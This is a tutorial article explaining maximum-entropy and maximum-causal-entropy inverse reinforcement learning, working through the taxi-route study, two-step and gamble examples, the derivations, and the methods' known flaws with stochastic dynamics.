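# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with and without solving the decision problem

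## What is being inferred, and why the answer is ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person or machine was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell gave an early formal statement of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had by then spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning coincide if both use the same conventions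 for the noise in people's choices.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. A driver choosing a route trades time against fuel, stress, safety and awkward turns, and probably could not say how much weight each gets. The researchers wanted to infer those weights from the routes alone.

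### The vocabulary of sequential choice

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. In the taxi model, a state is a road segment and an action is a choice of where to go at the next intersection, which gives over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. They are trivial on a road map, since a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road, but they might not be on ice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

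A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, one sequence of states and actions, with probability

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The probability of a trajectory is a product in which factors from the policy alternate with factors from the dynamics. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1.

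Most of the classical work assumes a linear reward θ·φ, where φ is a vector of chosen, measurable features of each state or action and θ is the vector of reward weights. The feature count f(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of the features along it, discounted if there is a discount, so the return is θ·f(τ). Ziebart and colleagues used 22 such counts, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

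Suppose a driver has two ways home. One takes 10 minutes and has 4 hard turns; the other takes 13 minutes and has 1. Put a weight of −1 on each minute and −c on each turn, and ignore discounting. The returns are −(10 + 4c) and −(13 + c), so the faster route has the higher return if c is below 1, and the slower route does if c is above 1. Finding the best route from known weights in this way is the forward problem. An observer who sees the driver take the slower route every evening can instead infer that c is above 1, meaning that the driver dislikes a hard turn more than an extra minute.

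### Why bother with the reward?

The inverse problem takes an MDP without its reward and a set of demonstrations (trajectories from the person or system whose reward is in question), and returns reward weights. An easier alternative is to copy the policy by recording what the driver did at each intersection and training a model to do the same. Copying may well be enough if conditions will stay the same and nobody cares why the driver made those choices.

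The usual argument for learning a reward is that it can be reused. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A copied policy contains "turn right here" and fails at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" and treat this as a founding assumption of reinforcement learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this is too strong a claim about learned rewards, which can in principle carry over to new dynamics, but only where those overlap sufficiently with the original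 in what behaviour can reveal about the reward.

People can also interpret a reward directly. Kang mentions health economists who want to quantify how doctors implicitly balance risk and benefit in treatment decisions. They want the weights themselves and don't aim to automate the decisions. Ziebart and colleagues could express their taxi weights in seconds, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads.

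On trips held back from training, the most likely route under the learned taxi model shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. This modest gain suggests that a sensible hand-written reward can already achieve most of the learned model's accuracy on this task.

### Too many rewards, too many policies

The evening driver's behaviour shows only that c exceeds 1, so values of 1.1 and 50 explain it equally well. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because every route is then optimal, including the one the driver took. All zeros is therefore a valid answer for any method that asks only for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) adds that some differences between candidate rewards are harmless, but others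 change the best behaviour only in states that the demonstrations never reached, so the data cannot show which reward is right.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling the question. Average the feature counts over the demonstrations, and look for a policy whose expected feature counts are the same. Because the return is θ·f(τ), the difference in expected return between the policy and the demonstrator is

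θ · (expected counts of the policy − expected counts of the demonstrator).

If the counts agree, this is zero for every θ, so the imitator does exactly as well as the driver under the driver's true weights, even if nobody knows them. If the counts agree only approximately, the difference in return is at most the length of θ times the length of the gap in counts. So if θ has length at most 1 and the counts agree to within ε, the returns agree to within ε.

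The number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows with the number of features, not the number of states, which makes the idea attractive for problems as large as a road network. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the imitator loses performance in proportion to the size of the misfit. But Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their algorithm may never find the expert's actual reward, since it guarantees only performance.

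Matching the counts does not pin down the behaviour either. Imagine a driver who always takes a route of 12 minutes with 2 hard turns. An imitator tosses a coin each evening between a route of 9 minutes with 4 turns and one of 15 minutes with none. The averages are identical, so under any linear reward in these two features the two drivers do equally well, although the imitator never once takes the demonstrated route. (A passenger with a train to catch in 13 minutes would disagree, but that passenger's reward is not linear in minutes.)

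The arithmetic is easier in a smaller case, the two-step example. An agent makes two moves, each left or right, and the only feature is the number of right moves. Suppose that the demonstrations average 1.5. At least three quite different policies match them:

- go right, then toss a fair coin for the second move;
- go right with probability 3/4 at each move, independently;
- go right with probability 3/4 on the first move, then repeat whatever that move was.

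Choosing among the possible reward weights requires a further criterion. Maximum-margin methods, which include Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm, look for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Ziebart and colleagues object that such weights may not exist when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Gammelli and colleagues reply, in effect, that one can allow violations of the margin but penalize them.

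### Entropy as a tie-breaker

The maximum-entropy approach breaks the tie by preferring the distribution that assumes least. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has none at all, because there is nothing left to find out. (Papers in this field mostly use natural logarithms, which multiply all these figures by 0.69 and change nothing else.)

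Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time, the relative entropy from a fair coin is 0.19 bits. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, point out that the order matters. A two-headed coin is 1 bit from a fair coin, but a fair coin is infinitely far from a two-headed coin, because it lands tails half the time and the two-headed coin never does.

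The 0.19 bits is the difference in entropy between the fair coin and the 3/4 coin (1 − 0.81). The same holds for any finite set of outcomes, so maximising entropy means staying as close as possible, in relative entropy, to the uniform distribution. One could instead stay close to some other reference distribution.

The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". In the two-step example, the policy that goes right and then tosses a coin has a trajectory entropy of 1 bit. The policy that repeats its first move has 0.81 bits. The policy that moves right with probability 3/4 each time, independently, has 1.62 bits, the most of any distribution over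 the four possible trajectories with an average of 1.5. Choosing the first policy would mean assuming that the agent never starts left, and choosing the second would mean assuming that it never changes direction. An average of 1.5 supports neither assumption. For constraints on averages like this one, the maximum-entropy distribution always makes the probability of a trajectory exponential in a weighted sum of its features, and those weights are the reward weights.

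How much we can infer using the maximum-entropy principle depends on how tightly the data constrain the distribution. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) gives the example of an atom that may sit at any of many sites in a crystal, where experiments give only the average of a cosine that depends on the site. With no information, the estimated chance that the atom reflects an incoming neutron is 0.50. An average cosine of 0.3 lowers the estimate only to 0.48, while an average of 0.95 lowers it to 0.09.

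Gleave and Toyer use a game to give a better argument for the maximum-entropy distribution than that it "assumes least". A forecaster assigns a probability to every trajectory and incurs a log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the trajectory that occurs. An adversary chooses the true distribution from all those that fit the known averages. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

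Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give the proof in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, and the two-step example illustrates it. A forecaster who announces "right with probability 3/4, independently" has a log loss of 4 bits if the agent never goes right, 2.42 bits if it goes right once and 0.83 bits if it goes right twice. Each right move reduces the loss by the same 1.58 bits, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of right moves. The adversary cannot change that average, so the expected loss is always 1.62 bits. No other forecast can guarantee a lower expected loss, because the adversary could choose the independent 3/4 policy, and any other forecast would then have an expected loss of 1.62 bits plus its relative entropy from that policy.

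Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise the principle, and that worst-case reasoning has its own problems. Taxi drivers are not adversaries, and a guarantee about predicting trajectories is not evidence that people choose their routes this way. The guarantee also takes the features as given. If drivers care about potholes but the features don't include them, the game still limits the forecaster's worst-case log loss, but the inferred reward will have no term for potholes.

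### What a method needs besides demonstrations

Fitting a reward on this principle requires computation, and often other things as well. Methods have up to three requirements, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

One is known dynamics, meaning the actual transition probabilities for each state and action. A road map provides these, but probably nobody can write them down for a robot hand pushing a loose object across a table.

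Another is a solver for the decision problem, meaning a routine that takes an MDP with a candidate reward and returns the best policy for it. The textbook example is value iteration. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return obtainable from each state, and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

until the numbers settle. Gammelli and colleagues note that this needs a complete model of the environment and becomes expensive when there are many states and actions. In inverse reinforcement learning the expense also recurs, because most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and finding the best policy for the adjusted version. Abbeel and Ng simply assume that a solver is available and call it in every round.

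The remaining requirement is the ability to try actions in the environment, or in a simulator of it, and observe the results. This is separate from knowing the dynamics, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes available dynamics and unlimited trial runs as a single common assumption. A simulator lets an algorithm try any action without providing a table of transition probabilities. Trial-and-error reinforcement learning can then serve as the solver, so a method that needs no known dynamics may still solve a full decision problem after every change to the reward. The taxi study, by contrast, had a complete map and needed no trial drives. An economist with a file of hospital records has no model of how patients respond and could not justify trying out treatments to improve an estimate of what the doctors wanted.

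## Writing down the maximum-entropy model

A road network allows far too many distributions over routes to compare by hand, so the maximum-entropy principle needs a formula. Ziebart and colleagues derive one for deterministic dynamics, where each action has exactly one outcome. If the starting state is also fixed, the agent's actions determine the whole trajectory. (The formula needs changes when outcomes depend partly on chance.)

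### From feature counts to an exponential

Write p(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ, and f̃ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1,

where the sums run over every trajectory that the dynamics allow. The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers: multiply each constraint by an unknown number, add it to the objective, and find where the derivatives vanish. With a vector θ for the feature counts and a number η for the total probability, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), the combined function is

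L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + η(Σ p(τ) − 1).

Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single trajectory, and setting the result to zero, gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + η = 0, so log p(τ) = θ·f(τ) + η − 1.

The term η − 1 is the same for every trajectory, and all it does is make the probabilities add up to 1. Calling it −log Z gives the model:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

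Z is the partition function. The probabilities are automatically positive. Because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, no other distribution that satisfies the constraints has entropy as high.

The derivation does not use a reward. The multipliers θ are called "reward weights" because θ·f(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under a linear reward, and the probability of τ depends on τ only through this return. Trajectories with the same return are equally likely, and a trajectory with a higher return is exponentially more likely. In a 2007 abstract, Ziebart and colleagues put a minus sign in the exponent, which turns the weights into costs but does not substantively change the model.

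The two-step example shows the formula at work.

| Trajectory | Right moves | exp(θ·f(τ)) | Probability at θ = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| left, right | 1 | e^θ | 3/16 |
| right, left | 1 | e^θ | 3/16 |
| right, right | 2 | e^(2θ) | 9/16 |

The third column sums to Z = 1 + 2e^θ + e^(2θ) = (1 + e^θ)². The expected number of right moves is 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which equals the demonstrated average of 1.5 when e^θ = 3. So θ = ln 3, or about 1.10, and Z = 16, which gives the independent 3/4 policy. If the demonstrations had averaged 1 right move, θ would be zero, because tossing a fair coin at each move gives that average.

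Z is a finite sum if trajectories have a maximum length. Otherwise it can be infinite, even when every step has a negative reward. Suppose that at each junction a driver can end the trip or continue in either of two directions, and that each continuation has a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ trips with n continuations, and each contributes e^(−cn), so Z is finite only if c is above ln 2, about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the maximum-entropy weights avoid this problem if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps. For the taxi data they also restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good routes, which saved time and left out many routes that go round in circles.

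### The same weights from maximum likelihood

A statistician could skip the entropy argument, assume the exponential form from the start, and choose the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z is (1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)), which is the average of f(τ) under the model. The gradient is therefore

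∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the counts match, which is the constraint in the entropy problem, so both routes lead to the same θ. Researchers still use this likelihood and gradient unchanged, for instance in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

Following the gradient raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts. In the two-step example, fitting can start at θ = 0, where the expected count is 1 and the gradient is 0.5. Adding the gradient to θ gives 0.5, where the expected count is 1.24 and the gradient is 0.26. The next two values of θ are 0.76 and 0.89, and later values continue to rise towards 1.10. The expected count is easy to compute with four trajectories. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there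 are about 10¹⁵ trajectories, and computing the expected counts becomes the most computationally demanding part of the method.

The second derivative of log Z is the variance of the feature count under the model (the covariance matrix, if there are several features). A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood ℓ is concave in θ, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Ziebart and colleagues, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the log-likelihood "convex", but only the negative log-likelihood is convex.

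The likelihood and entropy problems are duals, so solving one solves the other, and their optimal values differ only in sign. In the two-step example, the highest possible average log-likelihood is −1.62 bits and the highest possible entropy is 1.62 bits. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves a similar duality for linear rewards in a setting that also allows random transitions.

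### One reward, many trajectories

The model is a distribution over trajectories, not rewards, although *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces maximum-entropy methods as a way to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions". The 3/16 in the table is the probability that the agent goes left and then right. It does not measure how confident we should be that θ is 1.10.

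The fitted θ is ln 3 whether the average of 1.5 comes from four demonstrations or four thousand. The usual large-sample approximation puts the standard error of θ at 0.82 for four demonstrations and 0.03 for four thousand, but the fitted model doesn't include this uncertainty. A researcher who wants probabilities for different rewards can use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a prior over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that this method was hard to scale and had worked only in fairly simple environments.

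### Weights that run away, and weights that are not unique

Suppose that every demonstration in the two-step example goes right twice. The average is now 2, but the expected count 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ) is below 2 for every finite θ, so the gradient is always positive. It is 0.013 at θ = 5 and 0.00009 at θ = 10, so a program may well stop there and report a large θ that depends mostly on when it stopped. The same problem arises with the evening driver who takes the slower route every night.

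This can happen by bad luck. An agent that really moves right with probability 3/4 has about a 6% chance of producing five demonstrations in a row with no left moves. Having more features makes the problem more likely. For example, if ten recorded trips happen to include no hard right turns, the weight on hard right turns diverges to minus infinity. The usual remedy is to let the counts differ slightly, which amounts to penalising large weights.

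A different problem is that the reward may not be unique. It is unique only if no weighted sum of the features is the same for every trajectory. Snoswell and colleagues' statement that the approach leads to a unique reward is true only under this condition. The evening driver's two routes home take 10 minutes with 4 hard turns, or 13 minutes with 1, so minutes plus turns make 14 either way. If the driver takes the slower route on nine evenings out of ten, its return must be higher by ln 9, about 2.2. Each turn must therefore lower the return by 0.73 more than each minute does, but the effect of a minute remains undetermined. Determining it would require a third route with a different total.

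The taxi features seem to have this flaw too. Each mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under number of lanes. If we added the same penalty to every road type and subtracted it from every speed category, no route's return would change. The model's predictions would stay the same, and so would comparisons within a group, such as interstate against local road, but the weight on a single category means little by itself.

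### What the model assumes about mistakes

Dividing the probability of one trajectory by that of another removes Z:

P(τ₁) / P(τ₂) = exp(θ·f(τ₁) − θ·f(τ₂)).

A route whose return is 1 below the best is about 37% as likely as the best route, and one that is 5 below is less than 1% as likely. So the model assumes that people often make mistakes that reduce the return slightly and rarely make ones that reduce it a lot. This is often a sensible assumption, and the model can handle imperfect demonstrators because it gives every possible trajectory a nonzero probability.

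The exponential can also be justified without entropy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options. Let ψ(d) be the odds for a difference of d. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options are always more likely, the only solutions are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. Pitis applies this to single actions, as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, so using it to describe how people choose requires evidence.

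The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. We can infer only the product of β and the reward from behaviour, so a careful person with mild preferences is indistinguishable from a careless person with strong ones. The maximum-entropy model sets β to 1, and the scale of the weights θ then includes the effect of β. Only ratios of weights therefore have meaning outside the model, which is why Ziebart and colleagues had to fix interstate driving at 65 miles per hour before they could express their weights in seconds.

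Real mistakes don't fit these assumptions well, for at least two reasons. First, people have limited time and knowledge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to follow the exponential rule perfectly, someone would have to know the exact value of every option and then choose with some randomness. Second, many mistakes are systematic. If a driver avoids a tunnel because they wrongly believe it is always jammed, the learned reward will reflect a dislike of tunnels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses systematic mistakes made by people who compare the outputs of language models. Standard practice there is to use one β for all the data, but the paper proposes adjusting β so that judgements likely to reflect bias have less influence on the learned reward.

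### Whole routes or single turns?

Some earlier models apply the exponential rule to each action separately. At every junction, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. The resulting probabilities differ from those of the maximum-entropy model.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes from A to B that have the same return. Route 3 splits off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives each option at the first junction 50%, because both lead to equally good routes. Route 3 therefore has 50%, and routes 1 and 2 have 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, so the action-by-action probabilities change.

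The action-by-action model can even give the worst route the highest probability. If routes 1 and 2 are each better than route 3 by 0.3, 57% of trips take the shared stretch at the first junction, which leaves 29% for each of the two good routes and 43% for the bad one. The maximum-entropy model gives 36%, 36% and 27%. In the action-by-action model, routes through places with many branches lose probability simply because of the branches, an effect machine-learning researchers call label bias.

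On the taxi data, the difference was small but consistent. The action-by-action model's most likely route shared 77.3% of its distance with the real one, against 78.8% for maximum entropy. The match was at least 90% on 50.4% of trips for the action-by-action model and 53.0% for maximum entropy. The models differed more in the probabilities they gave to real routes. The average log-probability was −7.91 for the action-by-action model and −6.85 for maximum entropy, so a typical real route was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy.

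Equal thirds may not be the right answer, though. Suppose routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass. Most people would probably think of them as one route, and then the better forecast is 50% for route 3 and 25% for each of the other two. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an online study where participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. A separate group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that closely resembled the one already there. The exponential model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

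Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar trajectories exist. Their model predicted 47.5%, a much smaller error. Similar trajectories also affect inference. Because the exponential model splits probability among near-copies of a route, it infers too weak a preference from a demonstrated route with many near-copies and too strong a preference from one with few. The correction doesn't always help. With demonstrations pooled from 12 people who guided a robot arm, the ordinary exponential model gave more consistent results across different samples of alternative trajectories. The action-by-action model doesn't fix the problem, because it groups routes by where they fork, whether or not they are similar.

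### Hand-made features and neural networks

The taxi features leave out the time of day and the weather, so the model cannot represent a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour. The designer can add a feature for that road at that hour and keep the model linear, but must first think of the feature.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The gradient keeps its form:

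∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) · ∂r(s)/∂θ,

with the sum over states s. The bracket is the same for any reward. For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂θ is just the feature vector of s, and the formula reduces to the difference in feature counts. For a network, θ stands for all of its internal weights, and backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network, supplies the derivative.

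One of their tests shows what a linear reward can miss. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Turning a cell blue sometimes raises this reward and sometimes lowers it, but a weight in a linear model can only do one or the other. From 128 simulated demonstrations, with 30% of the actions random, the network recovered the reward accurately and the linear model did not. (A single hand-made feature for "exactly four blue" and another for "exactly five" would have rescued the linear model, if the designer had known to include them.)

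The extra flexibility has drawbacks. On an easier grid task, the network needed more demonstrations to match a method based on Gaussian processes, which estimate a state's reward from those of similar states. The likelihood is also no longer concave in θ, so two training runs on the same demonstrations can end with different rewards. Concavity fails because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the reward unchanged. Any maximum therefore has copies elsewhere, and the likelihood is usually lower halfway between two copies, which is impossible for a concave function.

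Gleave and Toyer add that a non-linear reward loses the original justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, although it seems to work well in practice. However, if the network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, and there is no penalty on the weights, the demonstrated and expected totals of those hidden units still match at a maximum. The imitator therefore does as well as the driver under any reward that is linear in these learned features, but the driver's own reward may not be linear in them.

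## When outcomes depend partly on chance

A driver who turns onto an icy hill may reach the top or slide back down. The trajectory depends on luck as well as on the driver's policy, and only the policy reflects what the driver wants. The exponential preference for high returns can apply either to whole trajectories, including the luck, or only to the driver's actions. This choice doesn't arise in the deterministic case, and it can lead to very different conclusions about the same driver.

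### The 2008 approximation

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues applied the preference to whole trajectories. Imagine a table o that fixes in advance where every action would lead from every state. Given the table, the problem is deterministic and the exponential formula applies. Averaging over all possible tables gives

P(τ) = Σ P(o) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ, o),

where the sum runs over the tables compatible with τ. This is usually impossible to compute, since 20 uncertain actions with two outcomes each already give more than a million tables. The researchers therefore assumed that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every table. Z then comes out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to the product of the transition probabilities along τ:

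P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) · p(s₀) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / Z(θ).

The taxi results don't depend on this approximation, because the road map was deterministic. But in their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues still give a version of the formula for stochastic environments.

### The same formula from relative entropy

Snoswell and colleagues considered the 2008 argument heuristic and found a derivation without approximations. Let q(τ) be the product of the dynamics factors alone, p(s₀) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Among all distributions p that match the demonstrated feature counts, look for the one with the smallest relative entropy D(p‖q). Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

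log p(τ) − log q(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant, so p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

This is exactly the 2008 formula. q does not sum to 1, because it has no factor for the actions, but rescaling it would not change the answer. If all trajectories have the same length, staying close to q is equivalent to staying close to the trajectory distribution of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning replaces that agent's policy with a chosen baseline policy.

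The derivation is sound, but it does not show that the formula describes anyone's decisions. The minimisation ranges over every distribution over trajectories, including those that no agent could produce. Any p factors into action probabilities and transition probabilities P′, and P′ need not equal the true dynamics P. With a fixed starting state, the relative entropy splits accordingly:

D(p‖q) = −(entropy of the actions) + (expected relative entropy of P′ from P, summed over steps).

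So the solution can alter the dynamics if doing so improves the match to the feature counts or raises action entropy by enough to outweigh the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same problem as an assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) adds that the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

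### How luck becomes choice

Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. A safe route pays 1. A gamble pays 1 or −100 with equal odds, so it can only match the safe route or do far worse. Without discounting, the trajectory formula gives these weights:

- safe route: e¹ ≈ 2.72
- gamble, win: ½e¹ ≈ 1.36
- gamble, lose: ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0

The gamble therefore has a probability of 1.36/4.08, or one third. This probability would be practically the same if the loss were a million instead of 100.

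The formula also assigns nearly all of the gamble's one-third probability to winning, although the coin is fair. An agent that took the gamble one time in three would lose one time in six overall, and its average return would be −15.8, whereas the average under the model is 1. Feature matching was supposed to guarantee that an imitator with the demonstrator's feature counts earns the demonstrator's return. That guarantee fails here because the matched counts belong to a distribution over trajectories that no policy can reproduce.

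Summing over the tables exactly would not have solved the problem. The gamble wins in half of the tables, so there both routes are equally good and each gets half of the probability. In the other half, the safe route gets almost all of the probability. The gamble ends up with a probability of one quarter, as if the agent had looked at the table before choosing.

The flaw distorts inferred rewards too. Suppose a driver takes such a gamble on 10 trips out of 100 and wins 7 times. Winning and losing are separate features with weights w and l, and the safe route has a reward of zero. Matching the counts requires ½eʷ = 7/90 and ½eˡ = 3/90, which gives w = −1.86 and l = −2.71. If the coin had split the ten gambles evenly, both weights would be −2.20, and the model would imply that the driver minds winning as much as losing. The difference between the weights comes entirely from the coin, because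 the driver's choices show only how unattractive the gamble is as a whole.

### Maximum causal entropy

The alternative is to hold the dynamics fixed and maximise only the randomness of the actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, define causal entropy as

H(A‖S) = Σ H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the second form applies to a policy that looks only at the present state. "Causal" means that each action depends only on what the agent could already know. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, use the same principle for very large populations of interacting agents.

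The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total wrongly favours actions with more random outcomes. Suppose two actions have the same reward, but one leads to a single state and the other to any of eight states with equal probability. Maximising total entropy gives the random action a probability of 8/9, while maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of 1/2. Osa and colleagues call this extra entropy from the transitions "bonus entropy", and warn that it draws policies towards the most random parts of the environment. The transition probabilities in the 2008 formula cancel this bonus, so that formula also gives 1/2 here, but it is biased towards lucky outcomes instead.

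The causal problem is to choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected feature counts, under the true dynamics, equal the demonstrated ones. Introducing multipliers θ for the counts, as before, turns this into a decision problem. For a given θ, the policy should maximise the expected sum of θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is the reward plus an entropy bonus. With a discount γ on both terms, the solution is

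Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the sum in the second line runs over actions. V is the soft value function. If trajectories have a fixed length, V is zero after the last step, and the calculation works backwards from there with separate values for each step.

The proof takes one identity. For any action probabilities π in state s,

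Σ π(a) [Q(s, a) − log π(a)] = V(s) − D(π ‖ exp(Q − V)).

The left side is the expected reward plus entropy from s onwards if the agent acts optimally after this step. The relative entropy on the right is zero only when π = exp(Q − V), so this choice is the best one and achieves V(s). Applying this at the last step and working backwards gives the whole policy. We then adjust θ until the expected counts match.

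These recursions differ from ordinary value iteration in one place: the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. The average over next states stays as it was. The trajectory formula changes that average as well, and without discounting its recursion is

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this version overweights unlikely but favourable transitions. For the gamble, it gives Q = log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 0.31, while the true average is −49.5. With the true average, the odds of gambling against playing safe are exp(−49.5 − 1), so the probability of choosing the gamble is about 10⁻²².

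For the driver who gambled on 10 trips in 100, the causal model requires ½(w + l) = ln(1/9), so the two weights must add up to −4.39. The model rightly leaves the individual weights undetermined, because separating them would take a second gamble with different odds. With a fair coin, no policy can produce seven wins and three losses on average, so trying to match those counts would push w up and l down without limit. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) avoid this by taking both the demonstrated and the predicted averages under the same dynamics, which here means counting five wins and five losses.

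The causal version also keeps the worst-case guarantee on log loss. The forecaster predicts one action at a time, using only past information, while known dynamics generate the states. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case loss in this setting. They say that maximising conditional or total entropy and then averaging out future states gives no such guarantee.

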